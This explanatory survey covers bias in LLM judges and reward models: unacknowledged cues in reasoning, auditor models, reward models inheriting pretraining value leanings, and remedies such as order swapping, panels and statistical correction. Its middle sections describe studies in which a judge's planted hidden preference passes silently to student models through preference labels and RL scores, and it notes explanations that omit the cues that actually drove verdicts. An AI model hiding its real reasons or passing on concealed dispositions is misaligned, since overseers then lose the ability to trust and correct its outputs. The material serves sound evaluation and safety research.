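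Other reasoning models do mention hints in their reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, keyword matching found acknowledgments of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The gap is large, although keyword matching is crude and the models were answering questions rather than judging. A provider that shows a short explanation instead of the reasoning may be withholding the more informative text.

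### What reasoning text can still show

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, compared the reasoning and answers of five small models on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labeled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased. For questions about age, socioeconomic status and nationality, the correlation between biased reasoning and biased answers ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. It was below 0.6 for every model and social category.

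The researchers emphasize that this link is weak, and a reader who relied on the reasoning would miss many biased answers. But with a correlation of 0.5, the reasoning provides far more information about bias than a label alone. The researchers counted every wrong answer as biased, so their figures include ordinary mistakes, which may make the link look weaker or stronger than it is.

A second experiment gives better evidence that a model's reasoning can influence its answer. When Rajwal and colleagues put a model's own biased reasoning into the prompt, its answers became more biased, and unbiased reasoning generally made them less biased. This applies only to reasoning that comes before the answer, since a justification written afterward cannot influence it.

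Another model can also recognize biased reasoning fairly well. A small DeepSeek model that read the reasoning reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where F1 accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. But the labels used for scoring came from Llama 3 70B, so the score measures agreement between two models. The score also concerns bias in the reasoning, which doesn't always carry over to the answer.

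*BiasTrace* (2026) found that patterns in the reasoning other than openly biased language, most notably overthinking, also predict biased answers. However, *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) annotated 257 pieces of reasoning about gender and found some that were logically correct but still led to a biased answer.

Since earlier text can influence a verdict, a developer can require the judge to set out its evidence first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open judges write notes with quotations from the texts, then score two summaries using only those notes, which they could no longer edit. The researchers first gave the summaries false source labels, then corrected the labels. The correction changed 76% to 85% of verdicts under an ordinary prompt, but only 5% to 22% when the judges scored from those fixed notes.

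Ties may explain much of this improvement. The two summaries were paraphrases of each other. Without labels, the judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of such pairs equal, while the ordinary judges almost never did. A judge that declares a tie both times counts as stable. A tie is the right verdict for two equal summaries, but these results don't show that locked notes would make verdicts more stable when one answer is better.

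### Having a second model audit the reasoning

Few users can read thousands of explanations, so some researchers give the job to another model. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer multiple-choice questions that included one of four misleading cues: a claimed majority, an expert endorsement, a distracting remark or the user's own opinion. A second model, the auditor, received the same prompt, including the cue, along with Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. Its instructions did not mention bias.

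On questions set aside for the final test, Qwen alone was right 80.5% of the time. Adding GPT-4o as the auditor raised this to 82.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the auditor according to the cue raised it to 88.4%. All of the gain over using GPT-4o throughout came from questions that included a user's opinion, where replacing GPT-4o with GLM-5 raised accuracy from 63% to 87%. Choosing the auditor this way works only if the developer already knows which cue the prompt contains.

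These gains don't show that reading Qwen's reasoning helped. The table compares each auditor's accuracy with and without that reasoning, on 200 questions per cue. Qwen itself scored 83.0% when the cue was a claimed majority and 65.5% when it was a user's opinion.

| Auditor | Claimed majority, alone | Claimed majority, after reading | User's opinion, alone | User's opinion, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
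| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 88.7% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.5% | 41.5% | 62.5% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.5% | 72.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 87.5% | 40.0% | 88.0% | 71.5% |

GLM-5 corrected many of Qwen's errors on questions with a user's opinion, but it did just as well without Qwen, so the developer could have replaced the judge with GLM-5 instead of auditing it. On questions with a claimed majority, four of the five auditors did worse after reading Qwen's reasoning. Simple deference to Qwen can't explain Kimi-K2.5's drop to 40%, because it would have scored 83% by copying Qwen's answer every time.

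The clearest success is GPT-4o with a claimed majority, where the pair scored higher than either model alone. Even there, Qwen's answer without its reasoning might have been enough to produce the gain. A tester could isolate the explanation's effect by running the auditor three times: alone, with the first judge's verdict, and with both the verdict and the explanation. If the auditor scored, for example, 81%, 84% and 89%, the explanation would have added 5 points.

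Wang and colleagues also tested the auditors on pairwise judging, with a prompt that stated the user's preference. Qwen's verdicts matched the reference labels only 25.5% of the time, while the audited verdicts matched them 45.0% to 53.0% of the time. Four of the five auditors did better after reading Qwen's reasoning than on their own. But random picks would match 50% of the time, so the auditors may have become less likely to follow the user without improving at telling which answer was better.

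### What the user gives up without the explanation

In the two studies of source and date labels, judges' explanations usually revealed very little about how the labels affected their verdicts. An explanation that doesn't mention a label is poor evidence that the label had no effect, and a fluent account of an answer's clarity can make a biased verdict look well founded. A developer shouldn't accept a verdict just because its explanation shows no sign of bias.

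An explanation that does mention a cue is more useful. If a judge writes that it chose the newer answer because it is more current, an auditor knows to test the date label. The ethnicity results show why the test is still necessary. Longer records can reveal more. Brown and colleagues' reviewers found deference to an expert's note in such records, though it was much easier to spot because they had records with and without the note.

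A tester can change the input and check whether the verdict changes, with or without an explanation from the judge. In the worked example, the tester found all 30 changed verdicts before reading any explanation. Restricting the judge to a verdict would have allowed the same test and lost only the three explanations that named the cue. If the judge returns probabilities, the tester can also see shifts too small to change the label.

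This method finds only cues that someone thinks to vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents an automated search for factors that influence a model's decisions but that its reasoning never cites as justification, and gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4's decisions on loan applications. The search needs no access to the model's internals, so testers could in principle adapt it to judges that write no explanation.

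Once the judge is in use, a developer can test whether a label or note affected a single verdict by removing it and running the judge again. Tone and style are harder to remove without changing the answer's quality, so the judge's explanation may be an auditor's only clue that they affected the verdict.

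## What score heads inherit and what scores pass on to trained models

A reward model returns a single number and no text, but its scores can still reflect the tendencies of the language model it started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models trained on the same human preferences score differently in systematic ways depending on their starting model.

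### Scoring the vocabulary as one-word answers

The study builds on a method that Christian and several of the same researchers introduced in 2025. A tester takes a question that one word can answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and has the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Sorting the scores shows which answers the model rates highest and lowest. The method uses no random sampling, and the tester doesn't have to guess which words will matter.

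In the 2025 study, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The same developer trained both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues measured such differences by comparing ten reward models from a public leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Scoring a whole vocabulary takes a separate run for every token, so for this comparison they scored only words from two lists that psychologists use to measure values in text. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The other covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

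The negative questions help check whether a word scores highly just because it is common. If that were why a reward model scored "family" highly, "family" should also rank high as the worst thing. Compared with the Gemma models, the Llama models ranked agency words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst thing, and the opposite held for communion words, as expected if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

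Both groups of models still gave high scores to communion words. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

The results for the second list were less consistent. The Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher as the best thing, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both the positive and negative questions, which looks more like a general preference for those words than a value.

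Size could also explain some of the differences among these ten models. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model has more than 8 billion. The developers also used different training methods and data.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the reward models inherited their leanings, the language models they started from should show them too. Christian and colleagues took two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and computed the log probability of each model answering with each of 82 nouns from the agency and communion list. The chat versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. So did the pretrained versions, which had no chat training.

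The researchers then compared the two models across their whole shared vocabulary. To do this, they treated the difference between the models as if a reward had produced it. When a developer trains a language model on a reward $r$ while penalizing it for moving too far from its starting point, the ideal result is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

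where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $r$ gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Apart from a constant for each prompt, it is proportional to the log of Llama's probability divided by Gemma's.

This ratio can be enormous for meaningless tokens that neither model would ever use as an answer. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, with $p$ for Gemma and $q$ for Llama:

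$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" with a probability of 0.05 and Llama with 0.40. The score is 0.225 × 2.08, or 0.47. A token whose probability is one in a billion for Gemma and one in a million for Llama has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but its score is only about 0.000003.

Of the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of three Gemma 2 and seven Llama 3 chat models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

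### How far more preference data reduces the difference

A shared pattern doesn't prove that the reward models got their leanings from the base models. For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. They used the Skywork collection of about 77,000 preference pairs and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback.

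The researchers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps of the Skywork run. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of the run, and then stayed about the same without closing. Each model had moved toward the other. The Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

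The amount of data affected the final gap, while its source made little difference. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more, and other base models may need more. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma one did, and its gap from the Llama model remained even with the largest sample. During the Skywork run, that gap didn't narrow at all.

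Llama and Gemma reward models that Yang and colleagues trained in 2024 also differed strikingly, despite training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. The training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the model's leanings. The result therefore doesn't show how much data it takes to remove those leanings from ordinary reward models.

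Most of this evidence comes from one-word answers to questions with no right answer. Preference data probably contains little about whether love is greater than freedom, so the base model's leanings have more influence there than on arithmetic questions. As with position bias, a small leaning matters most when two answers are otherwise about equal. An extra reward of 0.3 for one of two equal answers raises its probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.57.

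But training can amplify a small leaning. In the formula for the trained model, with $\beta$ = 5, if two answers were equally likely before training, an extra reward of 0.3 for one makes it 4.5 times as likely as the other. The penalty for moving away from the starting point doesn't solve this. If the trained model and the reward model come from the same family, the starting point and the reward lean the same way.

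The results are good evidence that a score head can inherit leanings from pretraining, but they don't show that it inherits tendencies added by chat training, such as agreeing with the user. Some preference models do reward flattery, but they could have learned this from the human ratings in their training data. A tester could check for inheritance by training two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from a pretrained network and the other from its chat version, and comparing how often each prefers flattering answers. The same test would work for decision heads on chat models.

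### Labels from a judge with a planted preference

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model can pick up the judge's bias. Usually the route is obvious, as when a judge that prefers flattering answers leads the model to give more of them. Two studies from 2026 tested a less obvious route, in which the judge has a preference unrelated to any of the texts it judges.

Both newer studies build on work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who had one model write lists of numbers and trained a second model on them. The second model picked up preferences of the first, such as a favorite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the two newer studies, the model in training, called the student, writes all the text, and the biased model only judges it.

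Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and now dated model, as student and judge. The student had no planted preference and wrote lists of numbers. The judge was instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. The researchers measured how much this instruction changed the probability the judge gave each list, then labeled the list with the largest gain in probability as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected.

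The researchers trained one student on these labels and another on the same labels reversed, then asked both multiple-choice questions about their favorite animal. With direct preference optimization, a common method for training on pairs, the two students' preference for the judge's animal differed by 13.3 points for cats, 13.2 for lions and 1.4 for pandas (apparently percentage points of probability). When the students were trained only to imitate the preferred or the rejected lists, the differences were between 1.2 and 2.3 points. Compared with a control, the original labels increased the preference and the reversed labels decreased it, which suggests that the labels passed the judge's preference on to the students.

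Magistrali and colleagues also report that a second round of imitation increased the effect for all three animals, but a second round of direct preference optimization reduced it for all three, from 13.3 to 8.2 points for cats.

In another experiment, the judge chose between two lists by giving a letter, and the researchers averaged the letter probabilities over both orders of the lists. This setup is much closer to ordinary pairwise judging. The table shows how often the student trained on the original labels favored the judge's animal more than the student trained on the reversed labels did. With no transfer, the expected share is 50%.

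| How the judge produced the labels | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the probability of each list (main design) | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| Choice between two lists, preference planted by instruction | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Choice, preference planted by training | 0% | 58% | 70% |
| Choice, preference planted by both | 2% | 84% | 62% |

The researchers describe the transfer from choices as weaker than in the main design. It went in the wrong direction for cats with all three judges, and for all three animals when the preference came only from an instruction.

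Percentages as extreme as 0% or 96% may also make the results look more certain than they are. They come from about 50 similar questions put to a single pair of students, so a slight difference between the two training runs could shift most of the answers in the same direction. The same problem affects the main design, although its results were more consistent across animals and training methods.

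Even the choice experiment differed slightly from ordinary judging, because its prompt called for the list that better reflected the judge's own preferences rather than the better list.

### Scores in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a form of training that developers now use widely. The student makes eight attempts at each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. The update depends on each attempt's standardized score,

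$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight scores.

The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's own model with a planted preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the log of the probability it gave that list. Magistrali and colleagues had subtracted a neutral judge's scores to isolate the planted preference. Kim and Choi used the judge's full score, which is more realistic because most of that score is unrelated to the animal.

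The researchers paired training runs that differed only in which of two animals the judge preferred, then compared how far the student in each run moved toward one animal's name relative to the other's. They did this in 48 settings, combining two student models, two ways of planting the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the student wrote too few valid lists.

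In 17 of the 48 settings, the students diverged at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about 5% of such findings should be false alarms. All 17 shifts were toward the judge's preference, and six occurred with lists that contained only numbers. In one of the 17, the student had at first written words that hint at an animal, such as "squishy" for a slug, but these accounted for only a small part of the signal.

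The shifts were small. In Kim and Choi's example, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animal names differed by a factor of about 1.07 between paired students. If one student found the names equally likely, the other would give them 51.7% and 48.3%. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in 12 settings. The students' choices shifted toward the judge's animal in two of these, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

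The best evidence that the effect is real comes from an experiment on the scores. In two settings, the researchers scored every list with both judges and trained both students on the average scores, which removed only the differences between the judges' scores. The difference between the students disappeared, although training changed them about as much overall as before.

#### Why the judge's model matters

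To a first approximation, one training step changes the student's preference by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta \sum_i A_i k_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $k_i$ is how much the student's preference for the animal shifts when list $i$ becomes more likely. Suppose there are two lists with standardized scores of +1 and −1. If their values of $k$ are 0.3 and 0.1, the preference grows by 0.2$\eta$. If both values are 0.3, it doesn't change, however clearly the judge favors the first list. Transfer therefore requires the judge to favor the lists that happen to move this particular student toward the animal.

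Judges built on other models usually favored different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 valid settings where the judge came from the other model family. They also found none in 16 tests with larger judges, half of which came from the student's own family. The average shift was 0.016 when the student's own model was the judge and 0.002 when the judge came from the other family, and the confidence interval for the 0.002 shift includes zero. A very small effect is still possible, but developers have more reason to worry about this transfer when a model judges its own outputs during training.

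It is also unclear whether the judge's attitude is passed on. When the researchers told the judge to hate an animal instead of loving it, it still preferred largely the same number lists. In six settings that they retrained with different instructions, they found transfer in five when the judge was told to love the animal, three when it was told to hate it, and two when the instruction only mentioned it. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the animal's name being in the judge's prompt.

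Kim and Choi then gave the judge a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student had shifted significantly in six of 12 settings, but in two of those it had moved away from the judge's preference. In three settings, the choices implied by the student's answer probabilities moved toward the judge's preference at some point in training, by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi call this a safety risk, and the results do suggest that scores can pass on more than a preference for an animal. But the changes were tiny, the models had under two billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the judge's preference.

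### What a test with ordinary verdicts would need to show

In the main designs of both studies, the score came from the probability that the judge gave to the text. When an ordinary judge decides whether A or B is better, its verdict depends instead on the logits of the two labels. An instruction about cats might make a list of numbers slightly more probable without making the judge prefer that list.

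Ordinary verdicts are also coarser than log probabilities. Eight different lists will almost never tie on log probability, but eight answers graded from 1 to 5 must include ties. Kim and Choi replaced the scores with ranks in two settings and found about as much transfer as before, so the order of the attempts seems to be enough to transfer the preference. Ties remove part of that order, so a judge that returns probabilities might pass on more of a hidden preference than the same judge restricted to labels, though neither study tested this.

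A convincing experiment would take two versions of one judge that differ only in a disposition and ask each which of two answers is better, using answers that contain nothing related to the disposition. The tester would first need to show that the two versions disagree more often than chance would explain, which takes many comparisons. If the disposition shifts an even choice from 50% to 51%, it adds only 300 verdicts in 30,000 pairs. This is still detectable because chance alone would typically cause a deviation of about 87.

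The tester would then train several students on each set of verdicts and check that students trained on different sets differ in the expected direction, that reversing the labels reverses the difference, and that removing the pairs the judges disagree on eliminates it. The difference should also appear in the students' actual answers and be large enough to matter. To show that the risk extends beyond planted preferences, the tester would have to repeat the experiment with a disposition the judge acquired in normal chat training, and with students from other model families.

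Finally, separate groups of student models could be trained on the same judge's verdicts, given as bare labels, as probabilities, or as labels after a written explanation. If the students trained on bare labels picked up less of the judge's disposition than the others, that would be evidence that restricting verdicts to bare labels limits what a judge passes on.

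## Correcting a biased judge and deciding whether to use it

Some remedies add only one sentence to the prompt, while others require thousands of extra judgments or hundreds of human labels. A remedy can reduce a measured bias without improving the verdicts, so a developer should check how often the judge agrees with reference labels before and after applying it.

### Instructions, hidden names and plain formatting

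The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore the cue that biases it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested this on three judges, all now outdated, by telling them not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written a résumé. It measured the gap between how often a judge picked its own version and how often it picked the human's, adjusted for quality. The gap fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. With a gap of 61 points, a judge still picks its own version about 80 times in 100.

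Instructions seem to do even less against position bias. Xu and colleagues found that they had almost no effect on bias from the order of a rubric, and all eight decision models in the October 2026 tests favored a position even though the prompt told them not to. An instruction is easy to add, so it is worth including, but it does not replace a new test.

Hiding the authors' names also takes no extra work, and it removes the effect of the names but not a preference for the text itself. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models compare their own answers with others of about equal quality, labeled only A and B. The models replied with a single letter, and the researchers counted a preference only if it held in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model preferred a given answer when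 neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Nine models significantly favored others' answers, but eight significantly favored their own, so neither anonymity nor a one-letter verdict prevents self-preference.

Formatting can also give an answer an advantage. In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Soumik (2026) compared nine judging strategies. He gave five judges from 2024 and 2025 the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with headings, bullets and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. The human figure is rough, because the two readers agreed on only 53% of pairs and one of them was Soumik. He recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging. This is easy to do,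 but it prevents the judge from giving credit for formatting that helps readers.

### Judging in both orders

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and the developer has to decide what to do when the verdicts disagree. Soumik recorded a tie in those cases. The table shows how often his judges matched the reference labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs (listed first) and about 200 LLMBar pairs. The last column gives the results of combining both orders, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning.

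| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
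| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

Judging each pair in both orders slightly improved every judge on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar. Much of this is explained by the rule that counts a disagreement between the two orders as a tie. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, so the extra ties were sometimes right. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong, and the rule can turn a correct verdict into an error but can't fix a wrong one. Calling a tie makes sense when the developer wants to know which verdicts to distrust, but not when every pair needs a winner.

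If the judge returns probabilities, averaging over the two orders avoids needless ties, and averaging the log-odds is better than averaging the probabilities. Suppose the content favors answer X by 1.0 in log-odds and the judge favors whichever answer comes first by 2.0. X then wins with a probability of 0.95 in the first slot and 0.27 in the second. Those probabilities average 0.61, whereas averaging the log-odds gives 0.73, the probability without the position effect. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this distortion generally makes averaged probabilities a poor fit for the Bradley–Terry model that many rankings use.

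Dropping the inconsistent pairs changes the sample, because the pairs that remain tend to be the easy ones. Suppose a judge gives consistent and correct verdicts on 120 of 200 pairs, picking system X in 84 of them. On the other 80, people would prefer X in only 32, so X's true win rate is 116/200, or 58%. Dropping the inconsistent pairs gives 70%, and counting each as half a win gives 62%. Dropping them produces the larger error here because it assumes that X does as well on hard questions as on easy ones.

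### Reasoning, rubrics and reference answers

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4 most. Part of its gain may come from declaring fewer ties, as its tie rate fell from 24% to 4% on MT-Bench. The five-criterion rubric had no significant benefit on MT-Bench and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points. The combined strategy gave the best result on MT-Bench, 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash at about $0.001 per judgment, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points.

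The combined prompt also made length bias worse. When one answer was a padded version of the other, four of the five judges moved toward the longer one. GPT-4o's preference for length, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.04 to 0.28. A developer who changes the prompt to fix one bias therefore has to test for the others again.

Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most criteria won overall. This makes it harder for one familiar feature to decide the result. Across four strongly biased models, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%. LongCat's remaining bias of about 9 points was still above the study's limit of 8. The researchers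 describe their baseline both as a one-letter choice and as separate scoring, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the criteria.

For questions with a correct answer, the developer can also put a reference answer in the prompt. This made judges considerably more accurate in tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Subramanian. Someone has to write and check the references, though, and a faulty one can make the judge reject a correct answer. Open-ended questions often have no single reference that would be fair to every good answer.

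### Panels of judges

A panel replaces one judge with several and takes the majority vote or the average. In the résumé study, the researchers added two small models with little self-preference, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, to each main judge. The gap in favor of the judge's own résumés fell from 82 to 30 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 23 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 72 to 29 for DeepSeek-V3.

These reductions don't show that the panel judged well. Two members that voted by coin flip would also halve the gap, because they would outvote the main judge a quarter of the time. If the main judge were right 90% of the time, that panel would be right only 70% of the time. A developer should therefore add models that judge well on their own, and should measure the panel's accuracy as well as its bias.

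Even good judges cannot cancel a bias that they share. Write judge *j*'s bias toward some feature as $s + u_j$, where *s* is common to all the judges and $u_j$ is its own. The average over *K* judges is

$$s + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} u_j$$

If the individual parts of the judges' biases point in different directions, their average shrinks toward zero as the panel grows, while the shared part, *s*, stays the same. Suppose three judges from different model families favor longer answers by 6, 8 and 10 points. Averaging their scores still leaves a bias of 8 points toward longer answers. If only one of the judges favors the family that wrote an answer, by 9 points, the panel's average bias toward that family is 3 points.

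Majority voting can strengthen a shared bias. If each judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, independently of the others, a panel of three picks it 65% of the time and a panel of nine picks it 73% of the time. Judges from different developers can also share biases. All five of the 2026 chat judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested reacted to emotional tone and to fake citations on the better answer.

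Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, use a panel's consensus to correct its members. They start from Elo, a rating system from chess in which each win raises a system's rating:

$$R \leftarrow R + K(r - \hat{p})$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $\hat{p}$ is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and $K$ sets the size of the update. With equal ratings and $K$ = 32, a win adds 16 points. UDA trains a small neural network to adjust $K$ and $r$ for each comparison, partly according to how closely each answer resembles one the judge wrote. If the network lowered $K$ to 20 and $r$ from 1 to 0.7, the same win would add only 4 points.

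UDA's network needs no human labels, because it is trained towards the average of the judges' original ratings. With ten judges, all now dated, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The spread of the judges' ratings also fell by up to 63.4%, but this is weaker evidence because the training rewards agreement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, the consensus will too, and UDA may reinforce it. A judge that was better than the consensus can also get worse. The method also requires every judge to answer every question and provide a full set of verdicts.

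### Correcting the statistics

Human labels make it possible to correct for a bias that no prompt removes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two error rates, which they estimate on a calibration set that both people and the judge have labeled. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge passes and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it fails. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average pass a share

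$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.7, the judge passes 60% of the answers from a system that is right half the time, and the formula corrects 0.60 to 0.50. The same judge would underrate any system that is right more than 75% of the time.

The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this is especially dangerous when a tester compares two systems using one set of error rates for both. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, and a correction with shared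 error rates put the worse system ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference between them, and distrusting near ties even when that difference looks small.

DIAL applies a statistical correction to whole rankings. For each judge, it models the log-odds that system *i* beats system *j* as the difference between their scores plus or minus a position effect. It extracts the ranking pattern that the judges share and uses human comparisons to rescale it. Ranking 20 systems from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 numbers, while rescaling the shared pattern requires estimating only one. Rescaling therefore needs far fewer human comparisons if people and judges rank the systems similarly. If they don't, the rescaled ranking stays wrong no matter how many comparisons the team collects, so DIAL can also shift weight from the judges to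 the human data.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgments. On Chatbot Arena, its rankings were close to those from held-out human votes, even when it had so few human comparisons that they sometimes couldn't produce a ranking on their own. DIAL also stayed stable when the researchers showed nearly all pairs in one order and added eight artificial judges that voted only by position. Like BayesJudge, it assumes a constant position effect for each judge, and it doesn't yet model ties in detail. Like Lee and colleagues' correction, it improves totals and rankings but doesn't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

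### Retraining the judge

Retraining changes the judge's individual verdicts. A developer can train the judge on both orders of each pair, or on pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Soumik cites *OffsetBias* (Park and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that such data can reduce bias. Li and colleagues found that decision training made most of the models they tested less sensitive to the order of the options.

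This remedy needs training data, computing power and access to the weights. Training may also leave other biases in place or add new ones, as it did in some of the decision models. Because the retrained model is effectively a new judge, a developer must repeat the whole audit, including tests with cues that were absent from the training data.

### A worked audit with invented numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether its new support assistant gives better answers than its current one. It can use a chat judge, which writes explanations and costs $7 per thousand judgments, or a decision model, which costs 4 cents per thousand. The new assistant and the decision model start from the same base model. All the figures in this example are invented.

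The team collects both assistants' answers to 2,400 customer questions. People choose the better answer for a random 400 of these questions, at $2 per label. They prefer the new assistant's answer 180 times (45%) and the current one's 220 times. The team uses these 400 pairs to test the judges and the other 2,000 to compare the assistants.

| Test on the 400 labeled pairs | Chat judge | Decision model |
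|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change on repetition | 6% | 1% |
| Verdicts that change when the answers swap places | 9% | 14% |
| Verdicts that change when a note claims 90% prefer the worse answer | 8% | 19% |
| New assistant's answer picked when it is worse | 33 of 220 (15%) | 66 of 220 (30%) |
| Current assistant's answer picked when it is worse | 27 of 180 (15%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |

The excess for order is 3 points for the chat judge and 13 for the decision model. The excess for the claimed majority is 2 points for the chat judge and 18 for the decision model. The team removes the order effect by judging every pair in both orders. When the two verdicts disagree, the team averages the decision model's log-odds and flips a coin for the chat judge. The last two rows of the table use these final verdicts. The prompts in this comparison contain no popularity claims, so the team can set aside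 the deference result.

The self-preference result matters more because the decision model wrongly favors the new assistant twice as often as the chat judge does on the same pairs. The cause could be the shared base model or something about the new assistant's style. To find out which, the team would need answers from other systems with and without that base, but it can correct the win rate without knowing the cause.

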